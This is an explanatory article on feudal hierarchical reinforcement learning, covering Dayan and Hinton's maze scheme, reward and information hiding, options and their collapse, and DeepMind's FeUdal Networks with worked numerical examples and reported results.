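# Feudal hierarchical reinforcement learning: managers, workers and the information hidden between them

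## Managers, workers and what can be hidden between them

Feudal reinforcement learning is a way of training software agents that splits control of a task between levels. A higher level, the manager, sets goals at infrequent intervals. A lower level, the worker, acts at every step and earns reward for reaching those goals. The name comes from Dayan and Hinton's 1992 paper *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, which modeled the hierarchy on a medieval fiefdom, where each lord has complete power over the level directly below and answers only to the level directly above.

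Many methods divide a task into parts, but feudal methods also deliberately hide information between the parts. A worker may have no information about the purpose of its goal, and its manager may have none about how the worker reached it. This affects how fast the system learns and how much an overseer can find out. An overseer is a person, or a system acting for one, who checks the goals managers set and what workers do.

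### The basic terms, in a corridor

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it is in some *state*, picks an *action*, and receives a new state and a number called the *reward*. Its rule for picking actions is its *policy*. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run, though most methods give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The discounted total is the *return*.

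Suppose a robot stands in a corridor of five cells with a charger in cell 5. It can step left or right. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always steps right has an expected return of 1 from cell 4, 0.9 from cell 3, 0.81 from cell 2 and 0.729 from cell 1. These four numbers make up the policy's *value function*, V(s). A related function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that has the correct Q for the best policy only needs to look up its state and take the action with the highest value.

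Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience. After every step it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward, s′ the new state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Start the robot with every Q at zero and α at 0.5. The first time it steps into the charger, Q(4, right) rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes, since every earlier step led from one zero to another. If it then walks straight to the charger again, the step from cell 3 picks up half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Cell 2 has to wait for the third trip. News of the charger travels back one cell at a time.

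Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise the expected return. Many use the *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better that action does than the policy's average in the same state.

On-policy methods learn only from experience the current policy has produced. Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, can also reuse old experience or another agent's, so they usually need far less interaction with the environment.

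### Why long tasks are hard for a flat agent

A flat agent has one level, which chooses every action directly. It handles five cells easily, but over hundreds or thousands of steps it has two separate problems, finding the reward and learning from it.

The most common way to explore is ε-greedy, which takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with small probability ε. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) illustrates its weakness with a "combination lock", in which one action at each step advances, the other ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the end. Random guessing opens a 20-step lock about once in a million attempts. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call this style of exploration dithering and point out that it also wastes effort on actions the agent already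 has good reason to think inferior.

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyzes a grid where the agent must make 13 moves without a detour. With a reward only at the end, ε-greedy needs on the order of A^H samples, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of moves. With four actions, that is about 67 million. The same method does well when the agent also gets "breadcrumbs", small rewards for reaching points on the route. A manager's goals can serve the same purpose if they are in the right places.

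The learning problem remains even when exploration is no longer an issue. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested four standard methods on four simulated robot tasks, training the agents on fixed datasets of up to a billion recorded steps. No method solved all four tasks, and every one failed completely on the hardest, which involved moving a large set of cubes. To find out why, they compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that looks 64 steps ahead in each update, using a combination-lock task with between 256 and 4,096 states. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the ordinary version's values were much further from the true ones. Its errors grew with distance from the end because each estimate depends on the next one, so errors accumulate along the chain.

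Dividing the policy into a level that proposes subgoals and a level that acts on them helped a lot, and on the cube task it was hard to get any success without it. On other tasks, looking further ahead in each correction also brought large gains. That change needs no hierarchy, so a manager is only one way to deal with the real obstacle of long horizons. Park and colleagues got meaningful success on all four tasks only by combining the two methods, and nothing they tried reached 100% on all four.

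### The two-level loop

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) has the simplest version of the loop. The manager observes the state and sets a goal. For the next c steps, a number called the *goal horizon*, the worker observes both the state and the goal and chooses the actions. After each action, a fixed rule computes the worker's *goal reward* by comparing the outcome with the goal. Most papers call this intrinsic reward. The manager receives the environment's reward, called the *task reward*, summed over the c steps, and then sets the next goal.

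The manager's problem is ordinary reinforcement learning on a longer timescale. Its actions are goals, and its next state is wherever the worker ended up. With c = 10, the manager makes 50 decisions in a 500-step task. The worker has a short task and receives reward soon after it acts.

In the 20-step lock, a manager could set a goal at every fifth position. Guessing five steps correctly takes 32 attempts on average, so a worker that remembers each stretch once it has found it needs about 128 attempts for all four, compared with a million for the flat agent. This comparison overstates the method's advantage because it assumes the manager already sets the right goals. A real manager has to learn them while the worker is still changing, so the same goal produces different behaviour at different points in training. This is called non-stationarity.

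Designs differ in when the manager regains control. In Dayan and Hinton's design, it did so when the state changed at its own level, for instance when the agent crossed from one region of a maze into another, rather than after a fixed number of steps. Designs also differ in how they represent goals. Some use the environment's own measurements, such as positions and joint angles, and others use a learned code that has no built-in meaning for a human reader.

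### Four things a level may not know

Dayan and Hinton set out two principles, reward hiding and information hiding. Together they cover four things, and a system can hide some of these without hiding the others.

Reward hiding keeps the *task reward* from the worker. The worker is rewarded for reaching its goal even if the goal was a mistake, and gets nothing for missing it even if its actions happened to serve the wider task. This helps early in training, because workers can become good at reaching places long before the system has ever completed the task. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) takes what it describes as a softer approach and trains the worker on a weighted sum of the task reward and the goal reward. Unlike a worker under strict hiding, this worker has some incentive to depart from its goal when doing so would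 bring more total reward.

The *purpose of a goal* is also hidden from the worker, separately from the task reward. A worker could receive that reward without any information about why the manager set the goal of reaching cell 30, or have access to the whole plan and receive none of the reward. In the 1992 scheme, each level receives the command from the level directly above but has no access to the command that level was given. "Go to cell 30" is the same command whether the robot is going there to charge or to deliver a parcel, so one skill serves both. Dayan and Hinton concede that a level with access to its manager's own orders might sometimes find a shortcut that bypasses the manager. But if every level had access to everything above it, each would face a problem as large as the original one, which would defeat the purpose of having levels.

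The *detail of the state* is hidden from the manager. A manager that sends an agent from room to room needs only the room the agent is in, not its position within the room. This leaves the manager with far fewer states to learn about. But what happens next may depend on the detail that the manager lacks, and Dayan and Hinton warn that this can make a problem insoluble. Later systems have largely given up this kind of hiding. In FeUdal Networks, both levels work from the same processed observation, and the manager in Nachum and colleagues' system receives the full state, though only once every c steps.

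Finally, the manager also does not see how the worker carried out a goal. In the 1992 scheme, a manager must be able to tell whether its goal was met and needs some measure of the penalties incurred along the way, but it gets no record of the worker's choices. This keeps the manager's learning problem small, but of all the hidden information, this is the most serious loss for an overseer. Someone who reads only the messages between the levels will see a command for a robot to reach the far door and a report of success after 40 steps. They can tell whether the robot scraped along the wall only if the designers included scraping in the penalty.

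### Options, and how they collapse

The *option* is the main alternative to feudal goals. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), defines an option in the standard way, as a policy, a set of states in which it may start, and a termination function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The upper level picks one of the available options, the option runs until it terminates, and the upper level picks again.

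A feudal goal describes something to achieve and comes with a test of success, while a label like "option 3" means only whatever that option does. The formal distinction is small, since a goal can serve as an option's label, and the survey treats goals and options as closely related. In practice, the bigger difference is often what trains the lower level.

Option-critic, the best-known method for learning options from scratch, gives every level access to the task reward. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) train the options' policies, their termination functions and the upper level's choices on the return of the whole task, without subgoals or extra rewards. They consider this a strength because training a worker on its own reward ignores how a change in its behaviour affects the overall objective, which their method measures. In a small maze of four rooms,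 their agent recovered faster than flat agents after the target moved. With eight options, it also beat DQN, a well-known flat agent, on three of four Atari games.

Vezhnevets and colleagues and Nachum and colleagues both report that options trained this way tend to fail in one of two ways. Either one option runs the whole task, or the upper level switches options at every step and so ends up choosing each action itself. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes the result in both cases as the same as standard reinforcement learning.

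A single option can take over because, as *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) explains, only the option that currently looks best is trained, so it improves while the rest fall further behind. Constant switching comes from the termination rule. Option-critic compares the value of continuing with the current option against the value of choosing again, and makes stopping more likely when continuing looks worse. If the value of choosing again is that of the best available option, continuing can never look better, so the rule can only push towards stopping. Bacon and colleagues saw their options get shorter over time and said this was to be expected, since single actions are in theory enough to solve any such task. To counter this, they added a small margin of 0.01 in favour of the current option. Others penalise switching with a "deliberation cost".

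Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, examined what options contribute in the four-room maze. Going from one option to eight cut the expected journey from 962.5 steps to 117.4. They then forced the agent to choose a new option at every step, so that no option lasted longer than a single action, and the improvement was almost the same, from 963.2 steps to 122.5. They traced the effect to the policies inside the options. Each policy kept choosing the first action that had looked good, and in a typical option about three fifths of the states were stuck on a wrong one. Extra options helped because they were seldom all stuck in the same state. When Liu and Jing restored random exploration inside the option during training, a single option needed 36.5 steps.

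The maze is tiny, with 103 cells besides the target, although the repair also worked for neural networks on a continuous version of the same floor plan. The experiments used options trained on the task reward and did not test feudal goals. The finding is still a good reason to be wary of any hierarchy when the evidence for it is a rising score.

The hiding in feudal designs gives them a defence against collapse. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose not to train their whole network end to end on the task reward, because the manager's goals would then have become "just internal latent variables of the model", with no meaning as goals. Rewarding the worker for following each goal gives it an incentive to behave differently when the goal changes. Bacon and colleagues' objection still applies, most strongly under strict reward hiding, because a worker rewarded only for reaching its goal gets no signal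 when reaching it does harm elsewhere in the task.

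## The original scheme: Dayan and Hinton's maze

The idea behind feudal learning is a few years older than the 1992 paper. In *Learning in Massively Parallel Nets* (1986), Hinton suggested letting some modules of a network set "reinforcement schedules" for others, which amounts to giving them subgoals, in the hope that learning would then scale to larger systems. Hinton's *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1987) added the argument that became reward hiding. A system that sets itself a subgoal can learn how to reach it, and what it learns can be useful later even if the subgoal was a mistake this time. The system can therefore assign credit for choosing a subgoal separately from credit for reaching it.

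Dayan and Hinton turned this argument into a working algorithm and tried it on a maze.

### Regions and commands

The agent has to find a target cell in a square grid with a U-shaped barrier, and it starts without knowing where the target is. Dayan and Hinton divide the grid into four quarters, each quarter into four blocks, and so on down to single cells. Their example, an 8×8 maze, has four levels: the whole maze, 4 quarters, 16 blocks and 64 cells. Each region larger than a cell has a manager, which sets tasks for the level below and gives out the rewards for them. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy is therefore also a worker for the level above.

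The goals in this scheme are five commands. Four are compass directions, so "south" means "go to the neighbouring region to the south", whatever the region's size. The fifth, written *, means "stop travelling and search for the target inside this region". The top manager always works under * because the whole maze has no neighbours to move to. At the lowest level only the four directions apply, since the agent cannot search more finely than it can move.

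In the maze, only one worker per level is active at a time, the one whose region the agent is in, so a manager can choose only the command. In principle, a manager could also choose between several workers, an arrangement Singh studied in the same year.

### From the top to a single step

Each manager has a table of Q-values for the commands it can issue. These values depend on the agent's location, at the level of detail just below the manager's own, and on the command the manager has received from above. In the maze they estimate path lengths, so the manager favours commands with low values.

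Suppose the agent is in a northern quarter of the 8×8 maze, two steps from the southern half. The top manager is under the command *, and its only information about the agent's location is the quarter. It issues "south". The quarter's manager receives that command and is told which block the agent is in. For each command it could issue, its table estimates the total path to either of the two blocks just across the boundary. If it also picks "south", which at its scale means the next block down, the block's manager receives that command and the agent's exact cell, and chooses a single step south.

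After that step the agent is in a new cell but still in the same block, so the quarter's manager does not act yet. The block's manager steps south again. This time the agent enters a new cell, block and quarter, so control returns to the top manager, which might now issue * if its values favour a search there.

Managers explore by choosing commands partly at random, favoring those with higher estimated values. Dayan and Hinton note that the system needs a time-out because some commands are impossible to carry out, such as searching for the target in a region that does not contain it.

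The learning rule has an unusual restriction. When a step changes the agent's region at some level, the rule updates that level's values only if every level below also did what its manager had ordered. Suppose the quarter's manager ordered "east", to get round the barrier, but the block's manager, still untrained, stepped south across the boundary. The agent would be in the southern quarter, as the top manager ordered, but only by accident, so neither the top manager nor the quarter's manager would update its values. Dayan and Hinton want managers to learn only from the "honest labour" of the levels below. Otherwise the top manager would credit "south" with a short path that its workers cannot yet follow on command.

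As a result, the system at first learns from the bottom up. The upper levels get little usable experience until the lower ones can carry out commands. Once the top levels learn the right commands, the system also learns from the top down.

### The two principles in the maze

Under *reward hiding*, each level earns reward only for carrying out its manager's command. In the accident above, the block's manager earns nothing for reaching the southern quarter, even though the top manager had ordered that move. If it had gone east as ordered, it would have earned its reward even if east led to a dead end. The dead end would then count against the quarter's manager, because its path would be longer.

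The rule also applies to managers in the middle of the hierarchy. Only the top manager receives the environment's reward (*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, 2024).

A two-level system can also learn without this rule. Dayan and Hinton describe independent work by Jameson, also from 1992, on balancing a pole. In one version, the lower level earned reward for following a trajectory that the higher level set. In the other, both levels received the same reward from the world. Both versions learned to balance the pole for long periods.

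*Information hiding* works in both directions. In the example above, the block's manager receives the command "south" but not the command given to its own manager. The top manager receives information about which quarter of the maze the agent is in, but not its route through that quarter.

A manager still needs information about whether its command was met and how much effort that took. In the maze, the command is met when the agent enters the right region, and the effort is the length of the path, which allows the manager to distinguish a direct route from a long detour.

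### What the hiding saves

The saving shows up in the number of values the system has to learn. In a 32×32 maze, a flat Q-learner needs one value for each of 1,024 cells and four moves, or 4,096 in all. A feudal system that quarters the same maze all the way down has five tables:

| Region the agent moves between | Locations | Possible commands from above | Choices | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
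| Quarters (16×16 cells) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 8×8 cells | 16 | 5 | 5 | 400 |
| 4×4 cells | 64 | 5 | 5 | 1,600 |
| 2×2 cells | 256 | 5 | 5 | 6,400 |
| Single cells | 1,024 | 5 | 4 | 20,480 |

The bottom table alone is five times the size of the flat one, because the best step from a cell depends on which of five commands the manager has given. The whole hierarchy has 28,900 entries, about seven times as many as the flat table, so hiding information does not make the feudal system smaller than a flat agent.

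Hiding information makes the hierarchy far smaller than it would be with nothing hidden. If the bottom level received the commands in force at all four levels above it, it would need separate values for 5×5×5×5, or 625, combinations of commands, and its table would grow to 2,560,000 entries. Hiding detail from the managers also reduces the number of values they need. The top manager needs 20 values because it distinguishes only four locations, and it would need 5,120 if it distinguished every cell.

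These numbers strengthen Dayan and Hinton's reply to the idea of letting workers bypass their managers. In this maze, a bottom-level worker that saw the commands from every level above it would face a worse problem than the original, because its table would be 625 times the size of the flat agent's.

Dietterich, in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar count and also measured the effect on learning. MAXQ is a hierarchical method in which a programmer defines the subtasks. In a small task where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, flat Q-learning needs 3,000 values. MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask uses the full state, and 632 if each subtask leaves out details irrelevant to it, such as the passenger's destination while the taxi is on its way to the pickup. In a noisy version of the task and in a navigation task, the hierarchy with full information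 learned more slowly than the flat agent, and the one without the irrelevant details learned much faster. The taxi hierarchy can need fewer values than the flat table because much of the state is irrelevant to each subtask, whereas the bottom level in the maze needs the exact cell whatever its command is.

### Why a larger table can still learn faster

When a flat agent uses one-step Q-learning, its value estimates spread back from the target one cell at a time, and opposite corners of an open 32×32 grid are 62 steps apart. At the top of the feudal hierarchy, no quarter of the grid is more than two moves from any other. Once the lower levels carry out commands reliably, the top manager has only 20 values to learn. Dayan and Hinton say that learning eventually proceeds from the top down because there are so few coarse states.

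The hierarchy also changes exploration. If the top manager judges from its values that the target may be in a distant quarter of the maze, it can send the agent there with one command. A flat agent that explores by varying single steps has to wander through the area in between.

The values the lower levels learn also don't depend on where the target is, except those for *. About 23,100 of the 28,900 entries are for getting from one region to another, and they stay useful when the target moves. In the flat table, every entry describes the route to one particular target.

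### The experiment

Dayan and Hinton compared their system with standard one-step Q-learning on a 32×32 maze. At intervals during training, they measured the number of steps the agent took to reach the target, averaged over all possible test locations.

The feudal system was slower than the flat agent at first because it wasted many moves that did not carry out the higher-level command and had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in the wrong regions. Later, it learned the way to the target much more quickly than the flat agent. Dayan and Hinton attributed this to better exploration. In mazes of different sizes, the feudal system seemed to overtake the flat agent sooner as the task became more complex.

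Dayan and Hinton then moved the target. Learning was again slow at first and then faster. The system could still find its way around the maze, but it took time to stop searching in the old place.

Dayan and Hinton tested only one kind of maze, and they urge caution because they had made little effort to tune the learning parameters. They do not report how much the results varied between training runs. The feudal agent differed from the one it was compared with in having managers, a search command, a ready-made map of regions and a different way of exploring, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. The moved target is the more informative test because it checks the specific prediction that knowledge of how to get around should still be useful when the destination changes.

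Johnson and Dana (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Pattern Prediction*, ran a smaller version on a 4×4 maze with two levels. When the manager's command was a direction, the agent did about as well as flat Q-learning. When the command named the quadrant to reach, it learned faster and ended with a shorter route. Unlike the flat agent, both feudal agents had a large early dip in reward, much like the slow start in Dayan and Hinton's 1992 experiment.

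Their scheme differed slightly from the 1992 system. Their manager lost reward if the worker found the target without following instructions, whereas a manager in the original learned nothing when this happened. The maze also had only 16 cells, and flat Q-learning should find the shortest route through it with enough training and proper exploration. Flat Q-learning's longer final route may therefore reflect the settings as much as the lack of a manager.

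### Costs of the scheme

Dayan and Hinton list several weaknesses of their design. The first is that each worker has to learn every task its manager sets, even tasks that don't help reach the target. Their trained system could travel efficiently between quarters in directions it never needed. This extra learning is wasted if the target stays put, and they expected the method to be more useful where tasks change.

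Some routes are also longer than they need to be. In the trained 8×8 maze, most of the chosen moves were right, except on one side of the barrier. In one cell near the edge, the agent went north when south would have been better, because of how the regions divided the space.

Dietterich (1999), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, uses an example to show why some loss of this kind is hard to avoid. A robot has to leave a room that has an upper and a lower door, and the better door depends on where the robot is going next. If the worker gets the same reward for either door, it learns a single way of leaving that it can reuse for every destination, but that won't be the best for all of them. To choose the right door every time, the worker needs information about the destination and has to learn a separate solution for each one. Dietterich calls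 a policy *recursively optimal* if each level does the best it can given the levels below, and *hierarchically optimal* if no other policy that fits the hierarchy would do better overall. A recursively optimal policy can be much worse than a hierarchically optimal one, but settling for it makes it possible to reuse skills.

Dayan and Hinton consider the managers' coarse view a more serious problem. Two cells in the same quarter may lie on opposite sides of the barrier. "South" might take two steps from one and twenty from the other, but the top manager has a single value for both. For cases where this makes the task insoluble, they suggest combining their system with a method by Moore and Atkeson that detects the problem and switches to a finer grid.

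Dietterich called these coarse states "unsafe" and said they were why the 1992 method had no formal guarantee about how well it performs or whether its values converge. Carvalho, Melo and Santos proved in 2023 that Q-learning converges in feudal hierarchies, as AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) recounts.

Dietterich also applied MAXQ to the feudal maze task and reports better performance, though without giving figures. The reason Dietterich gives is that MAXQ passes one more piece of information upwards. It calculates the value of a command as

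Q(i, s, j) = V(j, s) + C(i, s, j)

where i is the manager's own task, j is the command and s is the state. V is the worker's own estimate of what carrying out the command will cost from here, and C is the manager's estimate of what it will cost to finish its task afterwards. A feudal manager has only a single figure, learned at its own level, to cover both. In the barrier example, the worker's estimate would separate the two-step trip from the twenty-step one. The manager still gets no record of how the worker acts, so a hierarchy can give up a little of its information hiding and keep the rest.

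### An adaptation that failed

In a student thesis at Rhodes University, *Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning to Balance Conflicting Sub-Problems*, Robertson (2005) tried the scheme on a different kind of task. A creature on a 6×6 grid must maintain its food, water and health and avoid a hazard. To recover health it must rest in a shelter, which decays unless the creature fetches wood to repair it. Seven variables describe the situation: the creature's two coordinates, the levels of food, water, health and shelter, and whether the creature is carrying wood.

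Robertson followed the maze design and split each variable in half, which gave 2⁷, or 128, coarse states. Four directions are enough in the maze because a region has at most four neighbours, but in this task several variables can change in a single step, and "south" has no obvious equivalent. So Robertson let the manager name any of the 128 coarse states as the goal, including many that the creature could not reach from where it was.

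There were 16,384 pairs of starting state and goal, each with its own worker. Together the workers had about 28.8 million values to learn, compared with 225,000 for the flat agent, and only one worker could learn at a time. The flat agent learned a sensible routine of eating, drinking and repairing the shelter. The feudal agent's average reward never rose above 50, although a single good action could in theory bring a reward in the thousands. It also did much worse than the flat agent on a simplified version that rewarded only food and water.

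Robertson blames the number of commands, since the manager spent most of its time issuing impossible ones. The thesis can't rule out other causes, because the manager used a new and untested learning rule, which Robertson admits "could fail horribly", and the flat agent had been extensively tuned. Still, the number of commands alone shows how much the original scheme depends on the geometry of a maze, where a handful of commands covers every useful move and nearly all of them are possible. Dayan and Hinton supplied that structure by hand, which was normal at the time. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, found that every practical application they examined needed some built-in knowledge to work.

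### What a command means to a worker

A worker in the 1992 system does not need to understand its commands at the start. If all its values begin equal, "north" and "south" have no effect on its choices. It then earns reward for different moves under each command, and its behaviour under the two begins to differ. According to Dayan and Hinton, a command's meaning to a worker after learning is the way it influences the worker's choices.

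On this account, a command has two definitions. One is the designers' test of success, which counts "south" as done when the agent has entered the region to the south. The other is whatever the worker has learned to do when it receives "south". Training brings the two together only where the worker has practised. The manager can issue "south" in a cell the worker has never visited under that command, but the command has no particular effect there yet. An overseer can read the commands easily because the designers tied each one to a direction on a map, but has to inspect the worker's values or watch the agent move to find out what a command does.

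The labels don't affect how the system learns. If Dayan and Hinton had called the southern region "north" and changed the test to match, it would have learned in the same way. They compare the result to a rat whose mind is "a hierarchy of little Skinners", after B. F. Skinner, the psychologist known for training animals with rewards.

Dayan and Hinton also suggested that a manager might not need a ready-made set of commands. It could observe which states tend to follow one another and use those states as goals for its workers. They wrote that the manager need only reward the right transitions consistently. A worker can learn from consistent rewards, but a person may not be able to interpret the resulting goals.

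## FeUdal Networks: goals as learned directions

Dayan and Hinton gave their managers five commands and a map of regions. FeUdal Networks (FuN), which Vezhnevets and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2017, plays video games from the screen, and its manager learns an internal description of the game instead of being given commands or a map. The manager's goals are directions of change within that description, and the worker is rewarded for moving the game in those directions.

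### From the screen to an action

At each step, an image-processing network turns the screen into 256 numbers, z, which both levels use. The manager passes z through one more layer to get its own description of the situation, s. This description is a point in a learned space whose axes have no built-in human meaning.

The manager's memory network reads s and outputs a vector, which it scales to length 1 to produce the goal, g. Because every goal has the same length, g conveys only the direction in which s should move over the next c steps. Vezhnevets and colleagues set c to 10. The agent repeats each action for four frames, so a goal covers the next 40 frames, or about two thirds of a second of play.

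Unlike the manager in the basic two-level loop, FuN's manager produces a new goal at every step, and the system adds up the recent ones so that the worker's instructions change smoothly:

w = φ(g₍t−c₎ + … + g₍t₎)

Here φ is a learned linear projection that compresses the sum into 16 numbers. Meanwhile the worker's own memory network reads z and produces a table U, with a row of 16 numbers for each available action. Multiplying a row by w gives that action's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

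π = softmax(U w)

Suppose each row of the table had two numbers instead of 16, and there were two actions. The row for "left" is (2, 1) and the row for "right" is (0, 1). If w is (1, 0), the scores are 2 and 0, and the worker goes left with probability 0.88. If w is (−1, 0), the scores are −2 and 0, and that probability falls to 0.12. The worker computes the table without the goal, so the table is the same in both cases.

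The projection φ has no bias term, so it adds no constant to its output. With a bias, training could remove the effect of the goals and leave w constant, and the worker would then choose actions like a flat agent. Without one, w can be independent of the goals only if it is zero, which makes every action equally likely. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that the goal always influences the worker's choice. But only the rewards discourage the manager from always issuing the same goal, which would also make w constant, or the worker from responding to every goal by going the wrong way.

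### Rewarding a direction

Both levels learn from cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way:

d(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. If the goal is (1, 0) and s moves by (3, 4), the dot product is 3 and the lengths are 1 and 5, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. A movement of (30, 40) also scores 0.6, and one of (0.1, 0) scores 1, so the worker is rewarded for the direction of the movement, regardless of its distance.

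The goal reward at each step averages this score over the last c goals:

rᴵ₍t₎ = (1/c) Σ d(s₍t₎ − s₍t−i₎, g₍t−i₎), for i from 1 to c

Each term takes a goal from i steps ago and compares it with the movement since then.

Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can shift s in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction, such as swimming up for air, can also be useful in many situations. The maze command "south" had the same advantage, since it applied in every region.

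The manager learns from the task reward, through the update

∇g₍t₎ = A₍t₎ ∇θ d(s₍t+c₎ − s₍t₎, g₍t₎(θ))

where θ stands for the manager's parameters and A for its advantage. Suppose the manager issued (1, 0), s moved by (3, 4), and the return was better than expected. The update turns the goal towards (0.6, 0.8), the direction in which s actually went. If the return was worse than expected, the update turns the goal away from it.

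Unlike Dayan and Hinton's managers, FuN's manager therefore learns from lucky accidents, by making the accidental direction more likely as a future goal.

The system treats s as fixed while computing the update. Otherwise, training could improve the match between goals and movements by changing the manager's description of the game, without improving the goals.

### The assumption behind the manager's update

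The manager's update comes from a method that Vezhnevets and colleagues call the transition policy gradient. They treat c steps of the worker's behaviour as one long action, whose result is the state at the end. If p is the probability of ending in a particular state after a given goal, the standard policy-gradient theorem gives

E[ (R₍t₎ − V(s₍t₎)) ∇θ log p(s₍t+c₎ | s₍t₎, g₍t₎) ]

The worker's individual actions no longer appear, so the manager does not have to learn from them, but it needs a model of where the worker will end up.

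FuN assumes that the direction of travel follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a kind of bell curve for directions, centred on the goal. A direction's probability is proportional to e raised to its cosine similarity with the goal. Taking the logarithm leaves the similarity plus a constant, and the formula becomes the manager's update. The assumed distribution is broad, since the goal's exact direction is only e², or about 7.4, times as likely as its opposite.

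The assumption is false at the start of training, when the worker's movements are unrelated to its goals. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that it should become roughly true because the goal reward trains the worker to move in the directions it receives. They offer this as a reason to trust the update but do not measure how well the assumption holds. The worker also earns task reward, which can lead it to move in other directions.

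The manager also needs a long memory, so it uses a *dilated* LSTM. An LSTM is a standard network for sequences that carries information from one step to the next in a set of memory cells. The manager's version has ten groups of cells that share the same weights. Only one group updates at each step, so each changes every tenth step and can hold information for longer. The groups take turns and the manager pools their recent outputs, so it still processes every step. During training, FuN passes error signals back through 400 steps, compared with 40 for the usual flat agent.

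### Why no gradient passes between the levels

FuN is fully differentiable, so one could train the whole system as a single network on the task reward. Gradients from the worker's actions would then adjust the goals in whatever way made well-rewarded actions more likely. The goal vector (1, 0) might help the worker jump in one room and climb in another, without corresponding to any movement of s.

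That is why Vezhnevets and colleagues stop the worker's gradient before it reaches the manager. The worker's gradient trains φ, but only the manager's own update changes the goals. This update and the goal reward both tie a goal to a movement of s. Within the system, a goal therefore means a direction that the manager has learned to associate with good returns. A person can't read that meaning from the numbers, because the manager also learned the space in which the direction lies.

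Later work suggests that training through gradients does not always destroy meaning. Klissarov and colleagues note that several studies found interpretable options in systems trained only on the task reward. In some of Bacon and colleagues' experiments, for example, options tended to end at bottlenecks, the narrow points that connect parts of an environment.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) give a more direct counterexample in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained a network to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order, using data with no labels for which location an agent was heading for. They then froze this network and trained a second one to steer its internal activity, using gradients from the same prediction task. The second network learned codes that each sent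 the agent towards a meaningful subgoal, and it held each code for many steps before switching.

So a higher level can learn meaningful commands from gradients that pass through a lower one, but the lower level in this case was fixed and had already learned from goal-directed experts. FuN's levels start untrained and learn together from reward, so the goals can much more easily become arbitrary.

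### Results on games and memory tasks

Vezhnevets and colleagues compared FuN with a flat LSTM agent that had the same kind of image-processing network and about the same number of parameters. They measured training in epochs of a million steps. They ran each method 100 times with randomly chosen settings and plotted the average of the five runs with the best final scores. The curves show how each method performs with good settings, and a typical run may be much worse.

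In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past lethal traps to reach a key before earning any reward. The flat agent needed more than 300 epochs to reach a score of 400, which is earned by taking the key and opening a door out of the first room. Its score stayed at 400 until about epoch 900. FuN solved the first room in under 200 epochs, went on to several other rooms and scored up to 2,600. Two of the goals it learned corresponded roughly to the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had chosen by hand as subgoals.

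Vezhnevets and colleagues helped the flat agent in this comparison by widening its search for good settings and reporting the ones that worked best. But it used a discount factor of 0.99, while FuN's manager used 0.999. A reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value at 0.99 and about 61% at 0.999. Some of FuN's lead may come from this difference.

Results varied on ten other Atari games. FuN was well ahead on *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Amidar* and *Gravitar*, which require long-term planning. It also beat the flat agents by a factor of seven on *Frostbite*. The flat agents failed completely at *Enduro*, a racing game in which the player must drive for some time before scoring. The two methods were about equal on *Hero* and *Space Invaders*, and the flat agent won on *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*. Its best version on *Seaquest* and *Breakout* used a discount factor of 0.95, which suggests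 that these games mostly reward quick reactions and that planning far ahead helps little.

FuN also scored much higher than option-critic on three of four games, with more than 20 times its score on *Asterix*. This is only weak evidence that goals work better than options, because Vezhnevets and colleagues took the option-critic scores from its original paper, which built on a weaker learning algorithm.

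The memory tests used DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment. In the water maze, the agent has to find a hidden platform and then return to it from new starting points. In a T-shaped maze, it has to remember which of two objects brings a reward, and a harder version also varies the length of the corridors. In the last task, it sees one object and then has to choose the one that doesn't match. FuN learned faster and reached higher rewards than the flat agent on all four tasks. In the water maze, FuN searched widely for the platform on the first attempt and afterwards circled at the platform's distance from the centre. The flat agent always circled at about the same distance from the centre and didn't appear to use its memory.

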